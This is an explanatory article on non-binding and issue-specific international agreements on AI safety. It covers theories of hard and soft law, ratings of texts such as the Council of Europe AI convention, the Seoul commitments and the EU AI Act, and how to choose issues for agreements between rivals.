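# Non-binding and issue-by-issue agreements on AI safety

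## What non-binding, issue-by-issue governance of AI is

Non-binding, issue-by-issue governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to manage the risks of AI through voluntary commitments and agreements that each address one defined problem, rather than through a single binding treaty. Governments sign summit declarations, companies publish safety pledges, and states agree to share test results or accident reports. Nearly all international texts on AI as of late 2026 are non-binding, though many cover a broad range of issues.

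Governments disagreed openly over whether to take this approach or a binding one at the United Nations in September 2026. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models before release and for a possible new institution under the UN. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The next day President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. The leaders' call is itself non-binding, and it creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds.

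A treaty is a written agreement under international law between states, or between states and bodies such as the European Union. A state that signs a treaty signals support for it, but normally becomes a party only by ratifying it, which means formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. Hard law means legally binding rules, such as statutes and treaties in force. Soft law means written commitments or standards that create expectations about conduct but are not legally binding. Sovereignty is a state's authority to decide its own affairs, and a sovereignty cost is the freedom to decide that it gives up by accepting a rule or an outside authority.

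A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. The researchers who introduced the term in a July 2023 white paper defined it more narrowly in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security. They reserved it for models that could also have capacities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. The company commitments made in Seoul in 2024 defined the term by capability alone.

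### Three scales of hardness

The labels "binding" and "non-binding" are crude, because a treaty can be too vague for any state to break and a voluntary standard can be very precise. To describe such mixtures, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales on which any agreement can be harder or softer: obligation, precision and delegation.

Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound. A state that breaks a binding rule is legally responsible for the breach, so it owes reparation, and the injured state may retaliate in proportion. If a state breaks a non-binding commitment, the other parties can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. States that want a non-binding text have to make that clear, because lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.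 The governments behind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, did so by specifying that it could not be registered with the UN, as treaties are.

Precision is how clearly a rule tells the parties what to do. It matters more between states than within them, because a national court can give a vague statute a definite meaning over the years, whereas the governments that a vague international rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. A sign reading "drive slowly" would slow them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

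Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator or an international agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five authors, also use a shorthand. A capital O, P or D stands for a high level of obligation, precision or delegation, a small letter for a moderate level, and a dash for a low one. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which is binding, detailed and backed by a tribunal, is [O,P,D]. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has exact rules on ozone-depleting chemicals but no strong outside authority, is [O,P,–]. Its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, imposed binding duties in mostly general language and is [O,–,–]. In this scheme, a binding treaty that is weak on precision and delegation also counts as soft,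 although the word usually means "not legally binding".

The scales deliberately exclude whether states comply and how demanding the content is. A non-binding declaration can have the same text as a treaty. A row of capital letters is therefore no evidence of an agreement's depth, which is the extent to which it requires its parties to do something they would not otherwise have done.

### Three AI texts on the scales

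The scores below are an illustration, and a lawyer could dispute a letter here or there.

The international text on AI closest to hard law is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. As a treaty, it legally binds its parties, but its wording is loose. Parties must ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, and in places need only take measures that "seek to ensure" a result. For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will do the first and Ukraine the second. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national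 security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore leaves out much of what a frontier developer does before releasing a model.

During the drafting, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly acknowledged that the convention's provisions were general and abstract, and attributed this to the need to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions. The Assembly also proposed limiting the use of national security as a ground for not applying the convention, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

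Delegation is also low. A Conference of the Parties may recommend interpretations and help settle disputes amicably, but the convention sets up no court, and parties in dispute are to negotiate or choose another peaceful means of settlement. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, which might justify a small d. On a stricter reading, the convention is [O,–,–], the same rating as the Vienna Convention on ozone.

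Even the O is provisional, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the Union had ratified, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). It is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention also cannot take effect until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it would not have been in force before February 2027.

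The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that for now works mostly as a signal. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on Jimoh's analysis, explains the attraction for governments, which gain a reputation for supporting the first binding AI treaty without having to change much at home. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty does not oblige it to carry out anything in the convention.

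The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, rate low on obligation because no law requires the companies to keep them. Precision is moderate. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them, but each company sets its own thresholds. Delegation is low because no outside body has authority to rule on whether a company has kept its pledge. The commitments are therefore rated [–,p,–].

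The New Delhi declaration, which governments endorsed at the AI summit in India in February 2026, is a non-binding statement of shared aims. Its language is general, and nobody has the power to apply it.

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act is close to [O,P,D]. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026), a study of AI texts from supranational bodies, points out that the Act binds companies as well as governments, and that individuals can rely on it directly in national courts. The convention and the summit declarations are addressed to governments, and each government decides whether they affect companies.

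### Two choices that people run together

An AI agreement's legal force and its scope are separate decisions, but debate about AI treaties tends to treat them as a single choice between "a binding global framework" and "voluntary, piecemeal measures".

An agreement can be binding and narrow, or non-binding and broad. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was legally binding and quite precise. It prohibited nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and did not cover the rest of nuclear policy. Agenda 21, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, was non-binding but covered many questions of environment and development in great detail.

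AI agreements also vary in whether they are binding and how much they cover. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has a voluntary Recommendation on AI that sets general principles for all of AI. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary but cover only severe risks from frontier models. The AI Act is binding and covers AI in general, with rules that depend on the degree of risk. AI still has no equivalent of the nuclear test ban, a binding treaty among the leading powers on one well-defined danger.

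The two decisions can also change separately over time. States working to protect the ozone layer began with a vague framework and added the exact Montreal Protocol two years later. The drafters of the Council of Europe convention left room for the same step with a preamble that allows for further instruments on specific issues.

Keeping the decisions apart also makes the American position easier to understand. Trump's UN speech rejected global control of AI. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* noted that the United States and China were then discussing a communication channel for AI concerns ahead of a summit between their presidents. A government can refuse a common framework and still want an issue-specific agreement with its main rival, which could be binding or non-binding.

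If enough of these agreements accumulate, they form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern parts of one subject with no single body in charge, and AI governance already looks like one.

### Whether soft law is law

Some lawyers object to calling non-binding texts "soft law". The French jurist Prosper Weil made the classic case in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1983. He accepted the term for vague treaty clauses, but argued that texts that do not bind are not law at all. Weil thought it important to keep a sharp threshold between law and non-law. If it blurs, he argued, states may be accused of breaking rules they never consented to, and the rules they did consent to lose some of their authority. In Weil's usage, the Council of Europe convention would be soft law once in force, while the New Delhi declaration would not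 be law.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, take the opposite view. They argue that the category is worth having because non-binding promises create expectations about future conduct, and disappointing those expectations has consequences. Courts can seldom compel a state to do anything, so a state that breaks a treaty mostly suffers a loss of reputation, retaliation, or partners who stop cooperating. A state that breaks a solemn non-binding promise can suffer the same things in milder form. On this account, the threshold that Weil defended marks a difference of degree.

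The two sides agree about what a declaration is but differ over whether legal form in itself makes breaking a promise more damaging. Abbott and colleagues offer some support to each. Governments take great care over whether a text is binding, which suggests they think the difference matters. Yet non-binding declarations have also shaped what states expect of one another and led to firmer agreements. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was explicitly aspirational, preceded a binding covenant on civil and political rights. Abbott and colleagues thought that evidence was still needed on whether legal form changes behaviour when no strong third party backs it.

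Whichever side is right, Weil's warning is a practical reason to check whether an "international AI agreement" binds anyone and, if it is a treaty, whether it has entered into force.

### The main instruments in late 2026

The table lists the answers to those questions for the best-known texts. The entries for the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts and for the AI Act draw on Golpayegani and colleagues, and the convention's status is as of 23 October 2026.

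| Date | Instrument | Parties | Issue | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, revised 2023–24 | OECD Recommendation on AI | 38 members and 8 other states | Principles for AI in general | Not binding |
| 2019 | G20 AI principles | G20 members | Principles based on the OECD text | Not binding |
| Nov 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 193 countries | Ethics of AI in general | Not binding |
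| Oct 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments, for companies to adopt | Conduct of developers of advanced AI | Voluntary |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Risks of frontier AI | Not binding |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies at first | Severe risks from frontier models | Voluntary |
| Aug 2024 (entry into force) | EU AI Act | EU member states and firms on the EU market | AI in general, by level of risk | Binding statute |
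| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Signed by 20 states and the EU; ratified by the EU alone | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Treaty, not in force |
| Nov 2024 | US–China statement on nuclear weapons | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use them | Not binding |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Governments at the India summit | AI in general | Not binding |
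| Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders | Testing, incident reports, possible UN institution | Not binding |

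## Why governments choose agreements that do not bind them

Most of the best-known international texts on AI are non-binding. Companies seldom make important agreements this way, and Guzman and Meyer remark that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign a final agreement with its major suppliers that no court could enforce. Governments routinely sign non-binding agreements, even on matters as serious as banking supervision and nuclear exports. This is puzzling because international law offers so little enforcement that one might expect governments to use every available means of making their promises believable.

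Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that governments choose informal agreements because they are less visible and more equivocal than treaties, which publicly stake a country's reputation on a promise. He calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied, and notes that one resolved the Cuban missile crisis. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, takes binding agreements to be more common, and the UN's database held more than 50,000 treaties by July 2005. It is hard to determine which kind is more common because informal agreements leave no comparable record.

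### Speed and ratification

Governments can adopt a declaration without the legislative approval that a treaty often needs. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and some have been pending before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for decades. A president or prime minister who wants a result at a summit therefore has good reason to choose a text that needs nobody else's consent. The Bletchley Declaration was complete on the day 28 countries and the EU endorsed it, whereas the Council of Europe convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature.

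An informal promise can preserve the content of a treaty that the legislature would not approve. President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, in 1979, and gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration also refused to seek ratification, but announced that it would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did not either. Guzman and Meyer record that both governments followed its rules for several years. By Lipson's account, Reagan's officials argued for a year before the president publicly confirmed the pledge, and neither Congress nor the courts had to respect it. By 1984 Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking its "political commitments" as well as its legal ones.

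The difficulty of ratification only partly explains why governments choose non-binding agreements. Authoritarian governments rarely face a legislature that can stop them, and in British-style parliamentary systems the government normally controls parliament. American presidents can make agreements that bind under international law without a Senate treaty vote, either with simple majorities in both houses or on their sole authority. Neither China nor Britain endorsed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing of frontier models, and an independent legislature is not the main obstacle in either country.

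Non-binding agreements also take less administrative work, because officials who know a subject can conclude them without the clearances that a binding text requires. Competition regulators have long signed memoranda that commit them to little more than sharing information and keeping in touch. Government bodies that test AI models can do the same. Governments can also agree on non-binding texts in forums with little formal structure. Vabulas (2011) uses the term "informal intergovernmental organizations" for bodies that lack a founding treaty, a permanent secretariat, or both, such as the G-groups. Two of them, the G7 and the G20, have issued texts on AI.

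A drawback of quick adoption is that it skips the stage at which outsiders get a hearing. Raustiala argues that domestic campaigners usually press for binding agreements, partly because these receive more scrutiny and give campaigners more chances to influence policy. Guzman and Meyer add that the burden of ratification can itself be useful, because a government that takes an agreement through a difficult vote shows its partners how much it wants the agreement.

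### The cost of an outside authority

Even after a government has overcome the difficulty of ratifying a binding agreement, the agreement limits its sovereignty for as long as it lasts. The limits are substantial for frontier AI, because inspectors checking whether a country tests its models before release would need access to unreleased models, and perhaps to the data centres where companies train them. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, a paper on the international governance of AI, note that sensitivities about proprietary technology make it hard to design any mechanism that all sides would trust. A non-binding agreement lets a government decide how much access to give and withdraw it later.

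Even governments that value their sovereignty highly sometimes accept binding enforcement. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* discusses work by the political scientists Skodvin and Hovi, who list only five treaties with provisions for international enforcement: the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the statute of the International Criminal Court. The United States joined the first three and stayed out of the other two. Skodvin and Hovi conclude that Washington accepts enforcement when the benefits are large and the burdens small. Heritage considers this explanation reasonable as a starting point but not deep enough. If Skodvin and Hovi are right, American resistance to a binding AI regime depends on what the regime would deliver,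 and rules on frontier models would restrict American companies more than most.

A government also has less reason to accept a binding agreement if it already wants to reduce the harm out of self-interest. Verdier (2011) distinguishes harms that fall only on other countries from harms that also hurt people at home. In the first case, states need a treaty with enforcement because none of them has a reason to act alone. In the second, each government will do something anyway, and states form an informal regime that is flexible enough to adapt to national policy.

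Much of the risk from frontier models is domestic. A model that helps criminals write malicious software or plan a biological attack endangers the developer's own country as well as others. By contrast, Verdier's reasoning supports a treaty for military and surveillance systems meant for use abroad.

However, a country acting only in its own interest will regulate too weakly when some of the harm falls abroad. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) gives the example of acid rain. If 30% of the damage from Canadian pollution falls on the United States, Canada will weigh only the other 70% when it sets its rules. A country that hosts a large AI developer is in the same position, because it collects most of the profit and tax revenue but bears only part of the risk.

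### Breaches that cost both sides

Guzman and Meyer's loss-avoidance theory concerns what happens when a state breaks a binding agreement, whereas the arguments so far concern the burdens of keeping one. When one company breaks a contract with another, a court orders it to pay damages, which move money from the offender to the victim without changing their total wealth.

States almost never pay each other damages, and the penalties they do face leave the parties worse off overall. If Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, governments around the world would trust Russia less, but the United States would gain almost nothing from Russia's loss. Retaliation is worse because it hurts both sides. When the WTO allows a country to raise tariffs against an offender, consumers in the retaliating country pay more.

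States face a trade-off when they choose between a treaty and a declaration. Breaking a treaty harms the violator more, so a treaty deters some breaches that a declaration would not. Other breaches will happen whatever the form, perhaps because a government has changed or a war has begun, and then a treaty only adds to the damage. States that care about their joint gains will choose a treaty if the benefit of preventing some breaches outweighs the extra damage from the rest.

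A short formula captures the argument. Let *p* be the chance of a breach, *V* the joint value the parties lose when cooperation breaks down, and *S* the further value that sanctions destroy. The letters s and h mark soft and hard law. Compared with an agreement that everyone keeps, the parties can expect to lose p(V + S). Soft law is the better choice when

p_s(V + S_s) < p_h(V + S_h).

The numbers in the table are invented. They assume that a treaty cuts the chance of a breach from 30% to 20%.

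| Form | Chance of breach | Cooperation lost (V) | Cost of sanctions (S) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law | 0.3 | 40 | 2 | 12.6 |
| Hard law, moderate sanctions | 0.2 | 40 | 15 | 11.0 |
| Hard law, heavy sanctions | 0.2 | 40 | 30 | 14.0 |

The treaty is better when sanctions are moderate, the non-binding text is better when they are heavy, and the two are equal at sanctions of 23 units. The treaty saves 4 units of cooperation in either case (a tenth of 40), but it adds 2.4 units of expected sanctions when they are moderate and 5.4 when they are heavy. Heavier sanctions would normally also deter more breaches, but the example holds the chance of breach fixed to show how they increase the expected loss from sanctions.

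The same logic applies to courts and tribunals. Guzman imagines two countries that each gain 5 if both keep an environmental agreement and nothing if both break it. With a 50% chance of compliance, each expects 2.5. If a clause allows complaints to a tribunal, each also loses 2 in reputation after a breach. Each then expects 2.2 if the clause raises compliance to 60%, and 2.9 if it raises compliance to 70%. Compliance has to rise above about 64% for the clause to leave them better off. Guzman cites a survey in which only 20 of 100 treaties provided for dispute resolution, and 12 of those 20 were investment treaties.

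Under this theory, the case for a treaty gets stronger as the loss from a breach grows. With the heavy sanctions in the table, hard law becomes the better choice once *V* exceeds 54, and an AI agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe has a very large *V*. But this holds only if the treaty lowers the chance of a breach. If other governments cannot tell whether a company has trained a model in violation of the rules, a treaty deters little more than a declaration does and loses its main advantage.

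The theory also leaves out losses to others, because *V* counts only what the parties themselves lose. A soft agreement on dangerous models may therefore suit the two governments that choose it but be bad for everyone else the models could harm. The theory explains why states choose such agreements, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

### A cheap breach as a proposal

Lipson described informal agreements as more flexible than treaties, and Abbott and Snidal argued that states want room to adjust when they do not understand a problem well enough to foresee the effects of a firm rule. This argument seems to apply well to AI. A rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them could be out of date within a couple of years if developers learn to produce the same abilities with less.

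Guzman finds the argument that states choose soft law for its flexibility largely unconvincing. A state wants flexibility for itself but wants its partners to keep their word, and soft law weakens everyone's commitment. That would help only if treaties deterred breaches too strongly, which he thinks implausible because international sanctions are weak. States that foresee change can also write escape clauses, notice periods and amendment procedures into a treaty. Guzman and Meyer point out that soft law is not formally easier to amend either, because changing it may require everyone's agreement, as changing a treaty often does.

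The paper nonetheless defends part of the argument with what it calls the delegation theory. Delegation here means leaving one state or a few to revise the rules, rather than handing authority to a court or agency. States break rules for two different reasons. Some are cheating, and hope to go unnoticed while their partners keep complying. Others want a different rule, so they break the current one openly, announce what they now consider acceptable, and hope the other states will follow. An open breach of this kind amounts to a proposal to amend the rule. Under soft law it carries little penalty, so the rule can change without a negotiation in which any single party could block the result.

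One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines govern the export of nuclear materials. Its members formed it in response to India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and the guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. By 2005 the United States had come to see India as a stable democracy and a potential customer, and it negotiated a nuclear deal with India without first asking the group. Congress changed American law in December 2006. The unilateral move drew substantial criticism from other members, but the group accepted it in September 2008.

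Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose soft law when they doubt that today's rules will still suit them later, doubt that they could renegotiate those rules, and can look to one state or a small group to lead. The first condition fits AI better than almost any other field. Renegotiation would also clearly be difficult, because dozens of governments with very different interests take part in the AI summits.

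It is doubtful that AI meets the leadership condition. If one country had all the leading developers, its practice could settle what the rule now meant. But the United States and China are rivals that both have strong developers, and each could announce its own new version of the rule. Guzman and Meyer warn that cooperation can break down when several states amend a rule at once.

Suppose several governments make a non-binding agreement to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. One of them then announces that it will select models by measured ability instead, because the old threshold misses dangerous ones. If the others copy it, the rule improves within months. But the same government could, with as little penalty, announce that it will test models only after release, and call that an amendment too. Guzman and Meyer accept that lower penalties encourage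 both kinds of conduct. They also note that a state may agree to an amendment that leaves it worse off when the only alternative is no cooperation.

### Bargains between unequal parties

Treaties rest on the idea that all states are legally equal. Non-binding agreements let governments act on their unequal power without putting it in writing. Koremenos (2011) quotes the legal scholar Cogan, who attributes the prevalence of informal agreements to their ability to "reallocate authority to match" differences in power and interests that states cannot formally acknowledge. Abbott and Snidal make the milder point that a soft text lets each state fit a commitment to its own circumstances.

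Parties to an AI agreement are unusually unequal. A rule on testing frontier models would place a heavy burden on the few countries with frontier developers and almost none on the rest. A summit declaration can give all participants the same formal standing while those few countries do the testing among themselves. The Council of Europe took the alternative course, a treaty vague enough for everyone to accept.

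Raustiala describes this as a choice among several features of an agreement. States decide whether it is legally binding, how much it demands of them and how closely anyone reviews their conduct, and they can trade one feature for another. A government may accept a more demanding commitment if it is not legally binding. For this reason Raustiala, Guzman and Meyer believe that soft law will in many circumstances change behaviour more than hard law would. But the possibility of such a trade does not show that governments have made it, and a text can be both non-binding and undemanding.

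### Whose freedom of decision

Governments often defend non-binding agreements by saying they preserve sovereignty, but *Soft Law As Delegation* (Meyer, 2008) gives reason to doubt that they preserve it equally for all states. The paper describes the choice between hard and soft law as a trade-off between fair procedure and efficient rules. Under a treaty that requires unanimity, every state, even the smallest, can veto amendments. Soft law greatly weakens this veto by letting the states with the strongest interest change the rules through their own conduct. Meyer calls this process "oligopolistic", after markets dominated by a few large sellers.

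In the Indian case the other suppliers could complain, but the United States had already made its deal. A country without a frontier developer would be in an even weaker position if the American or Chinese government changed its mind about testing. It would have no vote on the change, and its citizens could be using the resulting model within days. This may explain why the call for mandatory testing came from Finland and Norway.

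A non-binding AI agreement mostly protects the freedom of host governments, those with AI developers in their countries, to decide how those developers may proceed. Other governments keep the right to restrict AI within their borders, most of which they would also keep under a treaty, but they get no say in what the developers build and release. If a host government leaves these decisions to its companies, it doesn't use its freedom either. Ullah and Sohail (2025) complain in *Regulating AI Across Borders* that the power to set norms then lies with company boards instead of parliaments.

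Soft law can also affect states that never agreed to it. Guzman and Meyer point to the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in a dispute between Nicaragua and the United States. The ruling is now integral to how lawyers everywhere understand the law of collective self-defence, although it formally bound only those two countries in that case. An international body that issued authoritative interpretations of a vague AI treaty could similarly influence every party, including those that disagreed with them.

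Meyer's criticism has limits, because a veto lets a small state refuse a rule but not impose one on others. According to *Collective Decision Making in International Governance*, the hallmark of a contract-like treaty is that it binds no party without that party's individual consent, which protects the United States and China as much as Norway. Power also shapes treaties. Raustiala expects strong states to get commitments that require little change from them and more from weaker states.

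Binding law can reach countries that had no part in writing it. The EU's AI Act applies to providers anywhere whose systems affect people in the Union, and Ullah and Sohail report that developers in poorer countries resent rules they cannot afford to follow. A smaller state gains influence by taking part in negotiations that the host countries also attend, which a treaty does not provide if those countries stay away.

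### The case for a binding AI treaty

One argument for a treaty is that it makes promises more credible. Suppose a government is deciding whether to make its companies hold back a powerful model until independent testers have finished. The delay is easier to accept if companies in rival countries must wait too, so the government needs to believe its rivals' promises before it acts. A treaty is the strongest evidence they can offer, because ratifying one takes some political effort. Under the loss-avoidance theory, a treaty is also the better choice where a breach could do enormous harm, because it deters more breaches, even if sanctions cause losses of their own.

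Domestic enforcement matters because companies, not governments, build most frontier models. A declaration gives nobody a legal claim against those companies. A treaty can oblige each party to legislate, and it can constrain legislatures, agencies and later governments that had no part in the original promise. Abbott and Snidal give this as a reason for using hard law. Reagan's pledge on SALT II, by contrast, did not bind Congress or the courts. Ullah and Sohail stress that a person harmed by an AI system in the EU may have a legal remedy, while someone harmed by the same technology elsewhere often faces serious obstacles to getting one.

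Equal obligations would also stop companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. Ullah and Sohail think a treaty would hold developers everywhere to shared standards for assessing risk, disclosing information and compensating victims, and would guarantee poorer countries a formal role in setting those standards. They propose tiered obligations and separate annexes for different sectors, so that equality would not mean identical duties for Kenya and the United States. They argue that soft law has already proven too weak for a technology of this size and speed. The acid-rain example supports one of their points, that a government left to itself will discount the harm its companies do abroad.

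Opponents of this view can reasonably reply that states write the treaties that will bind them and can make them shallow. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* associates shallow treaties with high compliance and little effect. Raustiala adds that the states an agreement demands the most from are the least likely to join it. The Council of Europe convention fits the pattern, and Ullah and Sohail themselves regret its limited geographical reach and its national security exemptions. A demanding treaty without the United States and China would still let companies move to avoid its rules, which is the problem the treaty was supposed to solve.

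Governments can do much of the domestic enforcement without a treaty. Any government can pass a statute, as the EU has done, and a non-binding agreement can help several of them pass similar ones. These laws address the complaint that nobody can hold companies to account, but only in countries that choose to legislate.

Wallach and colleagues would prefer a treaty, but they argue that international mechanisms for AI cannot wait for one, and that a later treaty could build on existing soft-law arrangements. They propose five components for governing AI internationally, four of which could start without a treaty: a neutral technical body to track standards, a toolbox for certifying that organisations meet them, software for auditing AI systems, and an observatory to keep governments informed. They think the fifth, a body with limited powers to promote compliance with global standards, does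 need a treaty. So even under their plan, the parts that can begin at once would give governments a good deal of information about a dangerous model, but would not give anyone the power to stop its release.

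## Splitting AI governance into separate issues

A different group of governments could run each component that Wallach and colleagues propose. Governments have dealt with climate change in much this way since the 1990s, though without planning to, and writers on AI have borrowed their account of such arrangements from work on climate change.

### How a regime complex forms

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Keohane and Victor place international institutions on a spectrum, from a single institution that sets comprehensive rules for a whole subject to many institutions with little or no connection between them. A regime complex lies in the middle, because its institutions are narrow and separate but linked. Keohane and Victor expect a single institution only when nearly all the most powerful governments want much the same thing across the whole subject.

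Governments have dealt with climate change through several agreements built around the UN's climate convention of 1992. Almost every country joined the convention, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The United States instead formed a technology partnership with five countries, including China and India. In 2009 the G20 agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and Britain and China made a deal to test cleaner ways of burning coal. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had cut warming gases by much more than Kyoto had.

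Keohane and Victor explain this outcome partly by the variety of the problems. Limiting emissions invites free-riding, because a country that does nothing gets the same climate as one that cuts its emissions. One country might reflect sunlight away from the Earth on its own, so the others would need a way to restrain it. Governments' interests also differ, so like-minded ones form clubs and keep the benefits for members. The most committed governments still want links between the clubs, so they can pay or pressure reluctant governments. Timing matters too, because the European Union took up the subject early and built its domestic policy around Kyoto's binding targets, which made it hard to accept a different design later.

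A set of loosely linked institutions can adapt where a single institution struggles to change. The Kyoto Protocol had one official scheme through which projects in poorer countries earned emission credits to sell. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of those credits did not represent real cuts in emissions, but governments found the scheme very hard to fix because every change went through the same politicised negotiations. Kazakhstan spent over a decade trying to join the group of countries with emission targets so that it could trade credits, but the procedures kept it out.

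The comparison that Keohane and Victor make is with the single regimes that governments would actually accept. They concede that an ideal one would do better, and that a complex can end in gridlock, contradictory rules or a race to the bottom. They propose judging a complex by six criteria:

- coherence: its parts support one another
- accountability: someone can hold participants to a standard
- effectiveness: it has suitable rules and reasonable compliance
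- determinacy: its rules have a clear meaning
- sustainability: it can survive political shocks
- epistemic quality: its rules fit the science, and its members can revise them

They judged that the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 did poorly on all six criteria, so their account is better evidence for why complexes form than for how well they work. The AI complex in late 2026 is probably weakest on determinacy and accountability, because most of its texts are imprecise and delegate little authority.

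### The case for dividing up AI

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick applied the theory to AI in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They identify four jobs for international bodies: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting collective security. These jobs call for different members. A scientific panel gains authority from wide membership, but only a few countries have the knowledge and power to settle the rules on military uses.

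The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, would be difficult to copy for AI. Each round of its assessments takes six or seven years, partly because thousands of scientists contribute and governments approve the result. That process helps governments trust the findings, but an AI report produced this way would be out of date before it appeared.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call the existing spread of initiatives the best fit for AI. They compare it to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route traffic around a failure. If one forum stalls, governments can continue in another, and if several try different methods, everybody can learn from the results.

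Their main example is the G7. Japan proposed a study of AI there in 2016. The work moved to the OECD, which adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 based its own principles on them. After the release of ChatGPT, Japan used the G7 again to start the Hiroshima Process on generative AI. Around 50 other governments later supported the resulting code of conduct, and the OECD developed a way for companies to report on how they apply the code.

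The example shows that a text can spread quickly from a small group to a larger one, but not that companies behaved differently as a result. The internet comparison also has a weakness, because the alternative routes that protect against accidental failure can also help a government or company avoid a rule. Kerry and colleagues point out that the internet's openness spread harmful material and left engineers to add security afterwards. They also expect the deepest cooperation among allies, and accept that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

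### Choosing an issue

Regime complex theory explains why governance of a subject splits into pieces, but it is less helpful for deciding which piece to start with. Some successful agreements offer clues. Keohane and Victor cite the treaty on North Pacific fur seals, under which a few countries could watch one another and shut others out. They also note that rules against oil pollution at sea worked much better once ships that broke them could lose access to major ports. Their later article, *The Transnational Politics of Energy* (2013), recommends small groups, commitments that fit national interests, and issues on which cooperation brings tangible joint gains.

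For AI, where the leading powers are rivals, these lessons suggest four tests. Rivals should share an interest in preventing the harm. Negotiators should be able to define the act that the agreement requires or forbids. Other parties should be able to observe a breach. A party that keeps the agreement should lose little of its competitive position. The ratings below are judgements about the United States and China, and officials with secret information might rate the issues differently.

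| Issue | Shared interest | Definable act | Observable breach | Little competitive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Incident reporting | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Theft of model weights | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Limits on training | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Biological misuse means using a model to help make a biological weapon. An epidemic could reach both countries, so both have reason to prevent it. Misuse is harder to define, because textbooks also contain some of the relevant knowledge, so an agreement would have to specify how much help from a model is too much. A foreign agency can test any model that is open to the public, but not one that a company or army uses internally. A developer would lose few customers by blocking the dangerous requests, although crude filters also hinder legitimate biologists.

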